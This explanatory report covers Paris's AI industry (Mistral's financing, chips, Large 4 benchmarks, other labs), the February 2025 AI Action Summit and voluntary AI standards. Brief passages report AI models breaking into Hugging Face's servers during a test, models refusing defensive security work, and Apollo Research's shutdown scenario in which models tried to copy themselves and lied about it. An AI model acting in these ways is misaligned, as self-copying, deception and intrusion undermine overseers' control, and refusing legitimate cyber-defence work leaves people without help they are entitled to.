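# Paris as France's AI hub and host of the 2025 AI Action Summit

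## Laboratories and companies in Paris, and how independent they are

Paris is the centre of artificial intelligence research and business in France. Most of the country's best-known AI laboratories and companies are in the city or the surrounding region, the Île-de-France. They include Mistral AI, which develops large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants. The OECD and UNESCO, which both publish international principles on AI, are also based in Paris. France authorised software that analyses surveillance video in real time for the 2024 Olympic Games, and in February 2025 the city hosted the AI Action Summit, a meeting of governments, companies and researchers. French politicians often present the Paris industry as Europe's alternative to American and Chinese AI. How much of an alternative it is depends on who owns the companies, whose chips they use and how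 good their models are.

### Why French AI gathered in Paris

Public research came first. Inria, the national research institute for computing, has been based in the Paris region since 1967, and the École normale supérieure, a small, very selective college in the Latin Quarter, has long trained many of the country's mathematicians. In 2019, Inria and the college's parent university, PSL, set up PR[AI]RIE with other research bodies and a group of companies. The institute funds research chairs and doctoral students in AI. The state backed it along with sister institutes in Grenoble, Nice and Toulouse.

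Facebook, now Meta, opened a Paris branch of its research laboratory, FAIR, in 2015. FAIR took on doctoral students jointly with French universities, so they could work on large neural networks at an American company without leaving the city. Two of Mistral's three founders, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, did their doctoral research at FAIR. The third, Arthur Mensch, took his doctorate at Inria and worked at the École normale supérieure before joining Google DeepMind.

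The state also paid for computers. Jean Zay, a supercomputer that the national research centre CNRS runs on the Saclay plateau south-west of Paris, went into service in 2019. In 2022 BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers coordinated by the company Hugging Face, used it to train BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). The training took about three and a half months on 384 processors and covered 46 human languages. BigScience then made the model available to download. BLOOM was about as large as OpenAI's GPT-3, so a public machine in France could evidently train a model of that size, though it relied on processors from the Californian company Nvidia.

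### Two views of the Paris industry

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. An open-weight model, such as BLOOM, has trained parameters that others can download and run on their own machines, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic offer their best models only as an online service. Sovereign AI means AI that a country or customer can run and control without depending on a foreign supplier. The European Union adopted the AI Act in 2024 and applies it in stages. The law sets duties for companies that market general-purpose AI models in Europe, and Mistral lobbied over its drafting.

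Mistral argues that Paris builds AI that Europe can control. Its vice president of science, Pierre Stock, told Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, that Europe can now build on foundation models of its own, "not only the application layer". His argument is about continuity of supply. In June 2026 an American export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for nearly three weeks. Nobody can withdraw a model this way from customers who hold its weights. Stock says banks, manufacturers and hospitals now ask for this assurance first.

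The opposing view is that Paris trains the talent and promotes "sovereignty" while chips, capital and the leading laboratories remain foreign. La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026), an article in a small independent French journal, notes that Mistral is building computing capacity in Europe but that the supplier of the critical chips is still American. FW.MEDIA's *Avec 3 milliards d’euros, MISTRAL change de métier* (2026) adds that a company that tries to control more layers of the business also takes on more costs, competitors and dependencies.

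People on the two sides mostly accept the same facts but disagree about which kind of control matters. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, the September 2026 announcement of its latest funding, lists four parts of sovereignty: data that stays inside the customer's organisation, models the customer can modify, computing capacity that is private and predictable, and systems the customer can audit. A bank could have all four while using American chips and a supplier with American shareholders. That may be enough for a bank, but a government that fears an embargo also has to consider where its next chips will come from.

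Another episode from 2026 complicates Mistral's case. Nolan reports that in July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test. Hugging Face's staff first tried to respond using Anthropic's models, but these refused much of the work on safety grounds. The staff then switched to an open model, which was useful in the way advocates of open weights promise, but it came from Z.ai, a Chinese company.

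### Mistral

Mensch, Lample and Lacroix founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023 and released their first open model, Mistral 7B, later that year. Its funding has come from Europe, America and Asia. *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips, led a €1.7 billion round in September 2025 at a valuation of €11.7 billion. ASML contributed €1.3 billion of the round in exchange for about 11% of the company.

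A year later Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Samsung Electronics led the round, with the Scaleup Europe Fund and the American investor PSG Equity as co-leads. The Grand Duchy of Luxembourg, Advent and funds managed by BlackRock became shareholders. Existing shareholders that bought more included Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank, as well as BNP Paribas and the American companies Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst, Lightspeed and Salesforce Ventures.

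FW.MEDIA calculates that €3 billion buys less than 14.3% of a company at that valuation, so Samsung cannot have bought control in this round. By the same calculation, existing shares gained about 54% in a year, less than the roughly 80% rise in the valuation, because part of that rise is the new cash. Mistral's announcement lists the investors but not their stakes or voting rights, so it doesn't show how much of the company American funds have acquired since 2023.

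#### Chips and data centres

Mistral began by renting computing capacity and now wants to sell it. In March 2026, it borrowed $830 million to buy 13,800 Nvidia GB300 processors for a data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris (Laurent, 2026, *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU*). The lenders were Bpifrance, BNP Paribas, Crédit Agricole, HSBC, La Banque Postale, Natixis and the Japanese bank MUFG. Eclairion, a French specialist, built the site, and the purchase was to bring Mistral's computing power there to 44 megawatts. Most of the lenders were French, as was the builder, but the loan paid for processors from Nvidia, an American company.

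Mistral plans to have up to one gigawatt of capacity across Europe by 2030, more than twenty times the Bruyères-le-Châtel figure. Almost none of it had been built when Stanciuc wrote in August 2026. To finance it, Mistral sells "European Compute Units". Customers commit money now, for around five years with no early exit, and receive computing time once the machines are running. The first five buyers were ASML, the travel-technology company Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini, the shipping group CMA CGM and Caisse des Dépôts, a French state financial institution. Stanciuc points out that ASML is now also a shareholder, and that an order from an investor is weaker evidence of demand than one from an unrelated company. Through Caisse des Dépôts, the French state is in effect a buyer too.

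Microsoft is also a customer of Mistral. In July 2026 it committed to use part of Mistral's European infrastructure in a deal worth several billion dollars, according to La Clé Publique. European companies usually rent from American clouds, so this reverses the usual arrangement, and the income should help Mistral build infrastructure. But an American company will occupy some of the capacity that Mistral presents as Europe's own. The deal is also in tension with Mistral's position on electricity. That same month, *France’s energy advantage is its AI edge, if it keeps it* (Stan, 2026) reported that Mistral had demanded that France reserve its cheap nuclear power for European firms and not sell it to American technology giants.

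#### How good is Large 4?

Mistral's most capable model is Mistral Large 4, which it opened to the public as a preview on 6 October 2026 and released as open weights on 29 October. It has about 1 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time. It uses a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a few of the model's many specialised blocks process each token (a word or piece of a word). Each answer therefore takes less computation than the model's total size suggests, although the whole model still has to fit in memory. Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia processors in its own European data centres. Stock described the cluster to Nolan as a 10-megawatt installation in France, "a fraction of what all the competitors use".

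Artificial Analysis (2026) provides the broadest outside comparison. The company runs many models through the same tests and combines the results in an Intelligence Index. It published the 27 October version two days before the Large 4 weights came out. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026), a review written with AI assistance, reports that the released model scored 26 on a slightly later revision of the index, ranking tenth among 23 models. The table compares that score and the results of two coding tests with those of competing models.

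| Test | Large 4 | Best Chinese model with released weights | A leading US model | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index v5 (general ability) | 26 | 32 (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3) | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) | Maier; Artificial Analysis |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (software tasks on a command line) | 41% | 40% (GLM-5.3) | 60.9% (Mythos 5.1) | Mistral; Nolan |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (code good enough for a project's maintainer to accept) | 19.7% | 28% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) | 46% (Claude Opus 5.5) | Mistral; Artificial Analysis |

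In general ability, Large 4 is well behind the American leaders and somewhat behind the best Chinese open models. It has drawn close to the Chinese models on coding, but the FrontierCode row should be read with care because it combines two runs of the test. Mistral reports 19.3% for DeepSeek's model, which puts Large 4 narrowly ahead, while Artificial Analysis measured 28% for what may be a newer version. Mistral's lead among open models may not last, because Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, another Chinese model, scored 67% on Terminal-Bench and 46 on the general index. Moonshot had not yet released the model's weights in late October.

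Mistral also reported 49.8% for the preview on a combined coding index, the average of three tests, and 48% for the finished model, although the finished model had gained 13 points on one of the three. Either the other two scores fell or the test conditions changed. Stock told Nolan that Large 4 was the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, but Mistral's own chart of the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index shows two open models above it, at 56% and 57% to its 51%. Large 4 has the top score on one part of that index, where a model must reproduce a real software flaw and then repair it. Maier notes that several American models score near zero on that part because they refuse the task.

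The model's cost is less clear. Artificial Analysis found that the preview cost more than four times as much per task as open models of similar ability, according to Nolan, but Mistral says the finished version uses 47% fewer tokens than GLM-5.3 on coding tasks. Under the licence, anyone may download, modify and use the model commercially, but a company that wants to offer it to others as a service needs a separate agreement with Mistral.

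Downing (2026), in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, still ranked the Large 4 preview as the best model from outside the United States and China. FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l’industrie de l'IA* (2026) judged it weaker than the best American systems but good enough to give hope of remaining competitive. If scarce computing power explains most of the gap, as Stock's remark about the 10-megawatt cluster implies, a successor trained on the larger Bruyères-le-Châtel installation should narrow it, and if the gap stays as wide, the main cause is something else.

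### The other laboratories

Mistral is the largest of several attempts to build European ventures on Paris research. Much of the talent came from FAIR's Paris staff, whose best-known work belongs to Meta. In February 2023 Meta published LLaMA, a family of language models that researchers around the world adopted and modified. Most of its fourteen authors worked in Paris, including Lample and Lacroix, who left within months to co-found Mistral. FAIR can therefore be cited as evidence either that Paris's AI research depends on American companies or that it helps create French ones.

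Edouard Grave, who also co-wrote the LLaMA paper, helped start Kyutai, a non-profit laboratory opened in Paris in November 2023. Xavier Niel, the founder of the telecoms group Iliad, Rodolphe Saadé of CMA CGM and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, provided nearly €300 million. Kyutai works mostly on speech. Its model Moshi, released with open weights in 2024, listens and talks at the same time, whereas older voice assistants wait for the user to finish, turn the speech into text, write an answer and read it aloud. In 2025 some of Kyutai's researchers left to found Gradium, which sells voice models and started with $70 million. Kyutai depends on donors, one of them American, who own no share of what it publishes.

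Charles Kantor and four former DeepMind researchers announced a $220 million seed round for H Company in May 2024, with money from Niel, Bernard Arnault and Bpifrance as well as Amazon, Schmidt and the venture firm Accel. Three of the four researchers left that August, before the company had released a product. Gautier Cloix, from the American software company Palantir, succeeded Kantor as chief executive in 2025. The company narrowed its work to agents, programs that carry out tasks by operating a computer through its screen as a person would, and published the weights of some of its smaller models.

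Yann LeCun, the French computer scientist who founded FAIR and shared the 2018 Turing Award, announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta. His new company, AMI Labs, has its headquarters in Paris and raised about $1 billion in March 2026, again from international investors. It works on "world models", systems that learn to predict how a situation will develop, because LeCun doubts that language models alone can lead to human-level intelligence.

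Foreign companies use their Paris offices for different purposes. Google does research there and competes with Mistral for researchers. It opened an AI centre in the city in 2024 for about 300 researchers and engineers, and members of its DeepMind team there have played a leading part in developing Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. OpenAI announced its Paris office in 2024, and Anthropic followed in November 2025. Both set up their offices chiefly to find and serve business customers and to deal with public authorities, so they compete with Mistral mainly for contracts.

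Station F, a campus that Niel opened in a former rail freight hall in 2017, houses about a thousand start-ups. Meta and Hugging Face have run an AI programme there, so this French campus has served partly to give start-ups access to American technology.

Companies announce many of the industry's alliances at VivaTech, an annual technology fair in Paris since 2016. At the June 2025 fair, Mensch and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented Mistral Compute, the infrastructure business that now depends on Nvidia's processors.

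### What public money bought

*La stratégie nationale pour l’intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report by France's national audit office, the Cour des comptes, examines the state's role in AI across the country. No other independent review deals as closely with Paris. The auditors investigated some twenty public bodies and interviewed about fifty people.

They estimated that the state spent €1.3 billion between 2018 and 2022, when it aimed to strengthen research, and found that officials had tracked the spending incompletely. For 2023 to 2025, when the aim was to spread AI through the economy, the state planned to spend €1.1 billion, a third less than it had first announced. By 30 June 2025, it had used 35% of that. The two sums total €2.4 billion over eight years, less than Mistral raised in September 2026 alone. Public money helped to train the researchers and bought them a supercomputer,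 but this amount could not have paid for a company that competes at the frontier.

The auditors at the Cour des comptes gave a favourable assessment of research and new companies. France had one developer of generative models at the start of 2023 and about ten soon afterwards. More than 1,000 AI start-ups were active in 2025, twice as many as in 2021, and they had raised nearly €2 billion in 2024. France rose from thirteenth to fifth place in a year in the Global AI Index, a ranking of countries. The auditors also counted it as a success that France hosts more research and decision centres of the world's leading AI companies than any other European country. Those centres could also be seen as a sign of dependence. The auditors' figures on jobs, rankings and funding measure activity rather than control, so they cannot show which interpretation is right.

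The criticism was that AI had not spread among French businesses as expected, that support for companies wanting to buy it was very modest, and that the public administration was behind in using it. Low adoption also affects independence, because a European supplier needs European buyers. If there are few of them, Mistral will depend more on customers like Microsoft.

### What would show independence

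Ownership is the easiest part of independence to check. A list of Mistral's shareholders, with their stakes, voting rights and any vetoes over a sale, would show whether the founders and European investors could refuse an American or Asian buyer.

Chips are the hardest dependence to remove. No European company makes processors that could replace Nvidia's for a training run like that of Mistral's Large 4, and the Cour des comptes asks only for a "realistic" ambition in this field. Europe has some leverage, because the factories that make Nvidia's chips need ASML's machines. An American embargo would stop Mistral from getting replacement processors, and within a few years the company would be training on older equipment than its competitors. The processors already in Bruyères-le-Châtel would still work, and customers would keep the weights they have downloaded. June's order against Anthropic's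 models makes such an embargo easier to imagine than it was when Mistral began.

The things to watch at the data centres are how many of the planned megawatts are running, who owns the sites and how much of the capacity Microsoft takes. On the Intelligence Index, Large 4 scored 6 points below the best released Chinese models and 32 below Claude Opus 5.5. A European customer can accept a gap of that size for routine office work, but it is much harder to accept in cyber defence, where the attacker may be using the stronger model.

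## The AI Action Summit of February 2025 and the dispute over its purpose

The French government used the AI Action Summit to attract money for the kind of data centres that Mistral depends on. France and India co-chaired the summit at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Britain had started the summit series to deal with the dangers of AI. France shifted the third summit towards the uses of AI and the investment it needed. People in the field still disagree about whether this corrected the series' focus or retreated from its original purpose.

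### From safety to action

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a declaration about the risks of frontier models, from criminal misuse to possible threats to human existence (Neuillé, 2025, *From Safety To Action*). Britain also founded an AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests models. At the smaller Seoul summit in May 2024, Japan, South Korea and Canada announced their own institutes, and a group of AI companies made safety pledges that were due at the Paris summit.

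To prepare the Paris summit, President Emmanuel Macron appointed Anne Bouverot, who has a doctorate in AI and had run a telecoms industry body and a biometrics company. In July 2024 she told the Washington AI Network podcast (2024) that the word "safety" draws attention to risks and so holds people back. She added that after two summits, governments had to show they were "not just meeting to meet". She wanted them to take stock of companies' existing voluntary commitments rather than seek new ones, then move towards common standards and published test results. The same month, an analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, concluded that France had given frontier risks a lower priority to promote its own vision of AI governance.

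France also had commercial and diplomatic motives. It needed American chips and capital, as Neuillé notes, but also wanted more independence from the great powers and more standing with emerging countries, which is partly why India was co-chair. With Germany and Italy, it had already tried to loosen the EU AI Act to help companies like Mistral.

Under Bouverot, five envoys each ran a theme, according to the organisers' *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*. Martin Tisné led public-interest AI, Sana de Courcelles the future of work, Roxanne Varza innovation and culture, Guillaume Poupard trust in AI, and Henri Verdier global governance. More than 700 people from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups took part in the working groups. Safety came under Poupard's theme, for which the organisers promised work on cyber security and malicious use, and a review of the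 companies' existing commitments. The agenda did not mention the possibility that an AI system could escape human control.

### What companies had promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and four more joined before the Paris meeting. Under the commitments, which carried no penalties, each company promised to publish a framework for severe risks by the time of that meeting. The framework had to set thresholds above which the company would consider a risk intolerable, and explain how the company would test for them and what safeguards it would use. If the safeguards could not keep a model's risks below the thresholds, the company was not to develop or deploy the model.

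Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks by the time of the Seoul summit. The American start-up Magic and the South Korean company Naver followed later in 2024. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 published theirs in the days around the Paris summit, and Elon Musk's xAI posted a draft. Mistral, the only French signatory, missed the deadline, as did China's Zhipu.

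The rush of publications suggests that the deadline worked. But the companies chose their own thresholds, so a published framework reveals little about how strict a company will be. *France's AI Action Summit*, an overview by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that none of the companies presented its framework at the event. Instead, they talked about innovation and showed new products.

### The case for investment

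Macron argued that Europe cannot shape a technology it does not build. In his speech on the first day, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), he announced €109 billion of private investment in France, which he described as comparable, for a country of its size, with recent American plans. He said that France had exported 90 terawatt-hours of electricity the year before, that most of its power was nuclear, and that the state had identified 35 sites for data centres. He answered Donald Trump's slogan "drill, baby, drill" with "plug, baby, plug". He also promised simpler rules and a "Notre-Dame" approach to permits, modelled on the rebuilding of the cathedral, with one person in charge and a fixed deadline.

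Bouverot's case was more about fairness. She told the Washington AI Network that people in Africa, Latin America and South-East Asia wanted access to computing power, data and training, and that most citizens would care more about detecting cancers than about how experts test frontier models. Researchers including Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford and Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face had made a related complaint about Bletchley, that talk of human extinction had overshadowed harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions. In *Expert Comment*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, also of Oxford, welcomed the change of focus but thought the summit had missed an opportunity on global governance.

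Bouverot had a weaker case when she said before the summit that there was no evidence that AI could escape human control. In December 2024 the testing organisation Apollo Research put leading models in a fictional scenario in which they faced being shut down. Some tried to copy themselves to another server, and some lied about it afterwards. The test was evidence of the kind she said did not exist, though it did not show that disaster was close, because the scenario was artificial and the attempts failed. In an article published three days after the summit, Bouverot (2025) herself listed loss of control among the concerns AI raises.

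### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

In *Remarks*, the American vice-president, JD Vance (2025), told the other leaders he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He argued that heavy regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and would favour the large companies already in it. Small firms, he said, had to keep paying for legal advice on the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, and some had simply blocked European users. He offered other countries a partnership but warned that the United States would not accept tighter rules on its technology companies. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, praised the speech as a defence of "permissionless innovation", the idea that inventors should not need approval in advance.

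Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* quotes several critics of Vance's speech. Jeni Tennison, who runs the non-profit Connected by Data, pointed out that Vance had championed competition and workers' interests, which she believes regulation is needed to protect. Macron and Vance both wanted fewer rules and more investment, but they wanted the industry in different places. Vance wanted the most powerful AI systems to be built in the United States with American chips, and American technology to be the world's standard, which was hard to reconcile with Macron's hopes for independence.

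The American delegation reportedly objected to the summit statement's emphasis on multilateral cooperation, inclusivity and the environment, according to CSIS. In a letter that July, the minister Baroness Twycross (2025) wrote that the British government agreed with much of the text but found it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security. She added that Britain had signed separate agreements at the summit on sustainability and cyber security.

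Tennison wondered whether Britain simply wanted to please Trump and American investors. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) reported that the government gave much the same reasons on the day as Twycross gave later, so she did not invent them. Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The change fits the official explanation, but it would also have suited a government trying to stay close to Washington.

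### What the statement contains

The "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet" lists six priorities: widening access to AI, making it open and trustworthy, encouraging innovation without letting a few companies dominate the market, improving AI's effects on work, limiting its environmental damage, and strengthening international cooperation. To pursue these aims, nine countries launched a platform for public-interest AI. The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and supported a network of observatories on jobs. They reaffirmed plans for a United Nations scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, both of which the General Assembly set up in August 2025. The statement contains no deadlines, sums of money or penalties.

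On safety, the signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, "noted" the companies' voluntary commitments, and promised to keep working on transparency and on AI's risks to reliable information. CSIS goes a little too far in suggesting that safety disappeared from the official documents, but the text contains nothing about frontier models, dangerous capabilities or loss of control, all central subjects at Bletchley. A footnote limits the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) to civilian uses of AI, as at the earlier summits. This excluded military questions, but the signatories could still have addressed criminal or terrorist misuse.

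Reports give different numbers of signatories partly because the list changed. The Élysée's first version has 58 country entries but only 57 countries, because Estonia appears twice, along with 15 organisations such as UNESCO and Hugging Face. The version on the Canadian Prime Minister's website removes the duplicate and adds Cambodia, making 58 countries, the figure in The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI*. The European Union and the African Union Commission bring the total to 60.

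The figure of 61 is harder to explain. CSIS applies it to countries and regional blocs together, which would require only one late signatory. Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reports that the Élysée said on the day that others might sign. Computer Weekly counts 61 countries, and Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) adds the two unions to that number, which probably counts them twice.

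### Safety outside the main hall

Researchers discussed the risks of frontier AI mostly at other events that week. The first full International AI Safety Report had come out on 29 January. Governments had commissioned it after the Bletchley summit, and about a hundred experts wrote it, led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. The report covers malicious use, malfunctions including loss of control, and wider effects on society, and it makes no policy recommendations. CSIS describes Bengio as "omnipresent" at the side events.

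On 6 and 7 February the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) held its first conference, at the OECD's headquarters in Paris. CeSIA, a Paris non-profit that works to reduce AI risks, organised a side event with Sorbonne University. Supporters of PauseAI, which wants to halt development of the most powerful models, protested in Paris and other cities. A counter-summit at the Théâtre de la Concorde brought together critics from journalism, teaching and the arts, who were worried mainly about AI's effects on their work.

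The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with extreme risks, urged countries not to sign the statement because it was vague and unambitious. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity". He thought AI systems might match a country of geniuses by 2026 or 2027, and that governments were moving too slowly on security risks and economic disruption. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had said before the summit that France seemed to be downgrading safety to show companies that it would not over-regulate them. All three assumed that powerful systems were coming soon, which would make a year spent on other subjects a serious loss.

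Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told Computer Weekly that the statement did not build on earlier safety commitments and contained no tools for holding companies to account for harm.

### What became of the €109 billion

Macron's total combined very different kinds of promises. *MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral, Nvidia Create JV for French AI Campus* (Che, 2025) puts the largest, from the United Arab Emirates (UAE), at up to €50 billion. The low end of the range was €30 billion, and the €20 billion difference is as large as the next pledge, from the Canadian investor Brookfield. The table lists some of the main pledges. The details for Fluidstack, Digital Realty, Apollo and Equinix come from Radio USA.

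| Investor | Pledge | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | €30–50 billion | AI campus with up to 1 gigawatt of capacity | Permits and grid contract for a site at Fouju |
| Brookfield | €20 billion | Data centres and related infrastructure | Site near Cambrai chosen in May 2025 for about half the money |
| Fluidstack | €10 billion in a first phase | Supercomputer running on nuclear power | Memorandum of understanding with the state; planned opening in 2026 |
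| Digital Realty | Up to €6 billion | Data centres around Paris and in Marseille | Expansion of an existing business |
| Apollo | $5 billion | Energy projects for AI | First part of the funding provided |
| Equinix | €750 million | Ten data centres around Paris and one in Bordeaux | Expansion of an existing business |

Amazon, the property company Prologis, the Swedish cloud provider Evroc and Xavier Niel's Iliad each pledged about €3 billion to €6.5 billion. Digital Realty and Equinix already ran data centres around Paris and might have expanded there without a summit. Fluidstack signed a memorandum of understanding, which is a weaker commitment than a building contract.

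The UAE's pledge has a well-documented project behind it. In May 2025 the Emirati fund MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia formed a joint venture, Campus AI, to build a campus in the Paris region with an eventual capacity of 1.4 gigawatts. RCR Wireless' *AI campus initiative unites MGX, Nvidia and French partners* puts the campus's cost at €8.5 billion, about a sixth of the UAE's upper figure. The partners chose Fouju, a village south-east of Paris. In January 2026 the grid operator RTE agreed to supply 240 megawatts by the end of 2027 and 700 megawatts before the end of 2029 (RTE, 2026). The contract was the first under a fast-track procedure that France had announced at the summit, so in this case the summit produced something a developer could use.

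*Calendrier du projet Campus IA* (2026), a timeline from the local authority Brie des Rivières et Châteaux, shows the project's progress as of early September 2026. The state issued environmental permits on 29 July, after a public inquiry in the spring, and the building permit followed on 28 August. The timeline lists the start of works for September, although its legend gives 2027–2028, and archaeologists were due to keep digging on 15 hectares until the end of 2026. The first three data centres are due in early 2028. World Construction Network reports that Eiffage has a contract for the electrical substation.

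Mistral became the venture's first customer in June 2026, when it reserved up to 200 megawatts, which would take more than four-fifths of the first block of power from RTE. But Mistral also owns part of the venture, so its order is weak evidence of demand, as is ASML's order from Mistral. The partners were already planning a second site and up to 3 gigawatts across France, according to Gulf Today's *MGX, Mistral and Bpifrance scale Campus AI to 3GW across France* (2026).

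Environmental groups oppose the campus. A petition on GreenVoice, *Non au projet de DataCenter de Fouju (77) !*, objects that it would consume the entire output of a nuclear power station. Running at its full 1.4 gigawatts all year, the campus would use about 12 terawatt-hours, or 14% of the electricity exports that Macron cited. France could supply one such campus from its surplus, but several would use up much of it. The project is also in tension with the summit's press kit, in which the organisers had described AI's growing energy use as unsustainable.

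The earlier €109 billion total does not measure money spent, and new announcements have made it harder to follow. At the Choose France investment meeting in June 2026, companies announced another €93 billion, but Nachez found in *Choose France 2026* that only €45 billion of it, all from the Japanese company SoftBank, was a firm commitment. Of the summit-era projects, Mistral's own is the furthest along. NVIDIA reports that Mistral's first deployment, with 18,000 NVIDIA GB200 systems, is already running.

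### The smaller initiatives

Current AI, the public-interest platform in the statement, began with $400 million from governments, foundations and companies and aimed for $2.5 billion over five years. It funds shared resources such as datasets in languages that commercial developers neglect. Mike Bracken of the consultancy Public Digital told Computer Weekly that funded new institutions such as Current AI mattered far more than the communiqué. Marcus was also hopeful, provided that Current AI got enough support and stayed independent.

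The Coalition for Sustainable AI started with 91 partners, including 37 technology companies and ten countries, according to the French Ecology Ministry's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025). One of its aims is to develop a standard way to measure AI's environmental impact. Companies often do not disclose how long they train a model or how much energy their chips use, so the coalition's success depends on persuading its members to publish those figures.

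ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) gives websites free software for finding child abuse material and other harmful content. Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox were among its founders, and it started with about $27 million. In October 2025 OpenAI worked with ROOST on an open-weight model that sorts content by a website's own rules. ROOST has a usable product despite its small budget, but it addresses online abuse rather than the dangers that frontier models may pose.

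Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, used the summit to announce InvestAI, which was to add €50 billion to the €150 billion that a group of European companies and investors had pledged. InvestAI includes €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI. By June 2025 the Commission had received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in building them.

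### Did the turn to investment cost anything in safety?

The data centres probably did not take money from safety research, because Brookfield or the UAE would hardly have funded that research instead. France could offer leaders' attention and its influence as host. The Paris summit produced nothing comparable to the Bletchley declaration on frontier risks, which both the United States and China signed.

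A different host probably could not have done much better. Trump had taken office three weeks earlier and had already revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety. An administration that rejected a statement as mild as this one would not have accepted strict duties for American companies. The American AI Safety Institute dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025, but this was due more to the election than to the summit. Other safety work continued. France set up its own evaluation body, INESIA, just before the summit, and Bengio's group published a second International AI Safety Report in February 2026.

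The loss is clearest with the Seoul commitments. The companies had until the Paris summit to meet them, the organisers had promised to review progress, and most of the leading developers had work to present. A public session comparing the companies' frameworks would not have required a new treaty or an American signature. It could also have embarrassed France, the host, by drawing attention to Mistral's lack of a framework.

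India kept much of the Paris approach when it held the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026. It called the meeting the AI Impact Summit, invited many countries and companies, and focused on access to AI and its economic benefits. Safe and trusted AI was one of seven themes. The United States and Britain endorsed the final declaration, which was again voluntary, so the format could still win American support. But a broad declaration is a poor substitute for checking whether companies have kept the promises they made in Seoul.

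## Voluntary commitments or binding rules

Mistral suffered no penalty for missing the Seoul deadline. People who want binding rules expect this of voluntary promises. They argue that a developer in a race keeps a promise while doing so is easy and drops it when it would delay a launch, unless someone outside the company can check compliance and punish violations. Defenders of voluntary standards answer that the United States and China would refuse any treaty strict enough to satisfy these critics. They say a standard without penalties can get both countries to join, keep pace with the technology, and become law later.

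### Standards from the OECD and UNESCO

In May 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI Principles, the first AI standard agreed between governments. Under the principles, AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights, and be transparent, robust and safe, and the people behind it should be accountable. Five further recommendations to governments cover matters such as research and skills. In May 2024 the OECD added that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm.

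Within weeks, the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed a version of the OECD principles, and by 2024 the principles had 47 adherents. EU lawmakers also took most of their definition of an "AI system" from the OECD. This is the best evidence that the OECD's work changed anything, but the change was to a law, and it is much harder to find a company that redesigned or withheld a model because of the principles.

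The OECD's policy observatory, online since 2020, collects national AI policies so that governments can compare them. It also runs an incidents monitor, which uses software to scan news articles from around the world for reports of harm from AI and group those that describe the same event. An event counts as an incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led to actual harm, such as injury, damage to property or a violation of rights, and as a hazard if harm was only plausible. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would qualify as an incident, but a similar attempt inside a company's private test would not appear unless the press reported it. A rise in the count may therefore reflect more harm or only more news coverage.

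In 2025 the OECD began publishing companies' own reports on how they follow the Hiroshima code of conduct, which the G7 countries had agreed in 2023. About twenty organisations filed in the first round, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They all responded to a common set of questions, so readers can compare the reports, but the OECD doesn't audit the answers.

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence covers more countries and goes further. All 193 member states adopted it in November 2021, and it rules out using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. UNESCO helps governments apply it through "readiness assessments". A national team answers a long questionnaire about the country's laws, economy, education, infrastructure and society, and UNESCO publishes the findings with advice. More than 70 countries have started or finished one. As with the OECD, the visible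 effect is on governments. Chile, the first to finish, used its assessment when it revised its national AI policy and drafted an AI bill.

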